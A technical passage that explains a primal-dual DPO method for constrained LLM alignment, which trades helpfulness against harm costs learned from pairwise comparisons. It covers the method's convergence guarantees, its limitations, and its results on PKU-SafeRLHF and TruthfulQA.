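Developers of language models face a constrained problem when they want helpful answers with little harmful content. A prompt $x$ plays the role of the state and the whole response $y$ that of the action. The reward $r(x,y)$ measures helpfulness and the cost $c(x,y)$ measures harm. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, maximise the Lagrangian

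$$\mathbb E\big[r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

with a budget of zero. The last term, averaged over prompts, penalises the model for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

Developers usually don't observe $r$ and $c$ directly. Human annotators compare pairs of responses, choosing the more helpful one in one dataset and the more harmful one in another. Du and colleagues assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing one response over another is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards or costs. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, has to train three models because it fits a reward model and a cost model to such data and then trains the language model by reinforcement learning.

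Du and colleagues need only two. They first train a model $\pi_r$ for helpfulness alone with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. For a given price, the best policy is then

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r-\lambda c)/\tau}\;\propto\;\pi_r(y\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda c/\tau}.$$

The second form shows how the helpful model becomes safer. If two responses are equally likely under $\pi_r$ and one has a cost that is higher by 1, then for $\lambda/\tau=2$ that response becomes about seven times less likely than the other. Solving for the cost difference gives

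$$c(x,y)-c(x,y')=\frac{\tau}{\lambda}\left(\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_r(y'\mid x)}{\pi_\lambda(y'\mid x)}\right).$$

The algorithm substitutes this expression into the probability of the harm comparisons and fits $\pi_\lambda$ directly. It repeats this step over several rounds as the multiplier $\lambda$ changes.

Du and colleagues bound the resulting policy's shortfall in the objective and its constraint violation. With a fixed dataset, the bounds depend on how well the comparisons cover the relevant prompts and responses. A version that collects new comparisons online adds exploration bonuses and removes this dependence.

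These guarantees concern a simpler problem than the one in the earlier sections, because each episode has a single decision, as in a constrained contextual bandit. The difficulty is that the feedback consists of comparisons, which reveal only differences in cost. Adding the same constant to the cost of every response would not change any comparison, so a developer also needs information about the absolute level of harm to check a budget of zero.

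The constraint also applies only to the expected cost. Du and colleagues would ideally require every response to have a cost of at most zero, but they consider this too hard to enforce with neural networks. Because costs can be negative, very safe responses can offset harmful ones, so a model that satisfies the constraint may still produce some harmful text.

Du and colleagues report a state-of-the-art balance between helpfulness and harmlessness in experiments on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of helpfulness and harm comparisons, and TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. Their method did better than SACPO, which also trains two models but needs to know the optimal Lagrange multiplier in advance, and about as well as P-SACPO, a SACPO variant without a theoretical guarantee.
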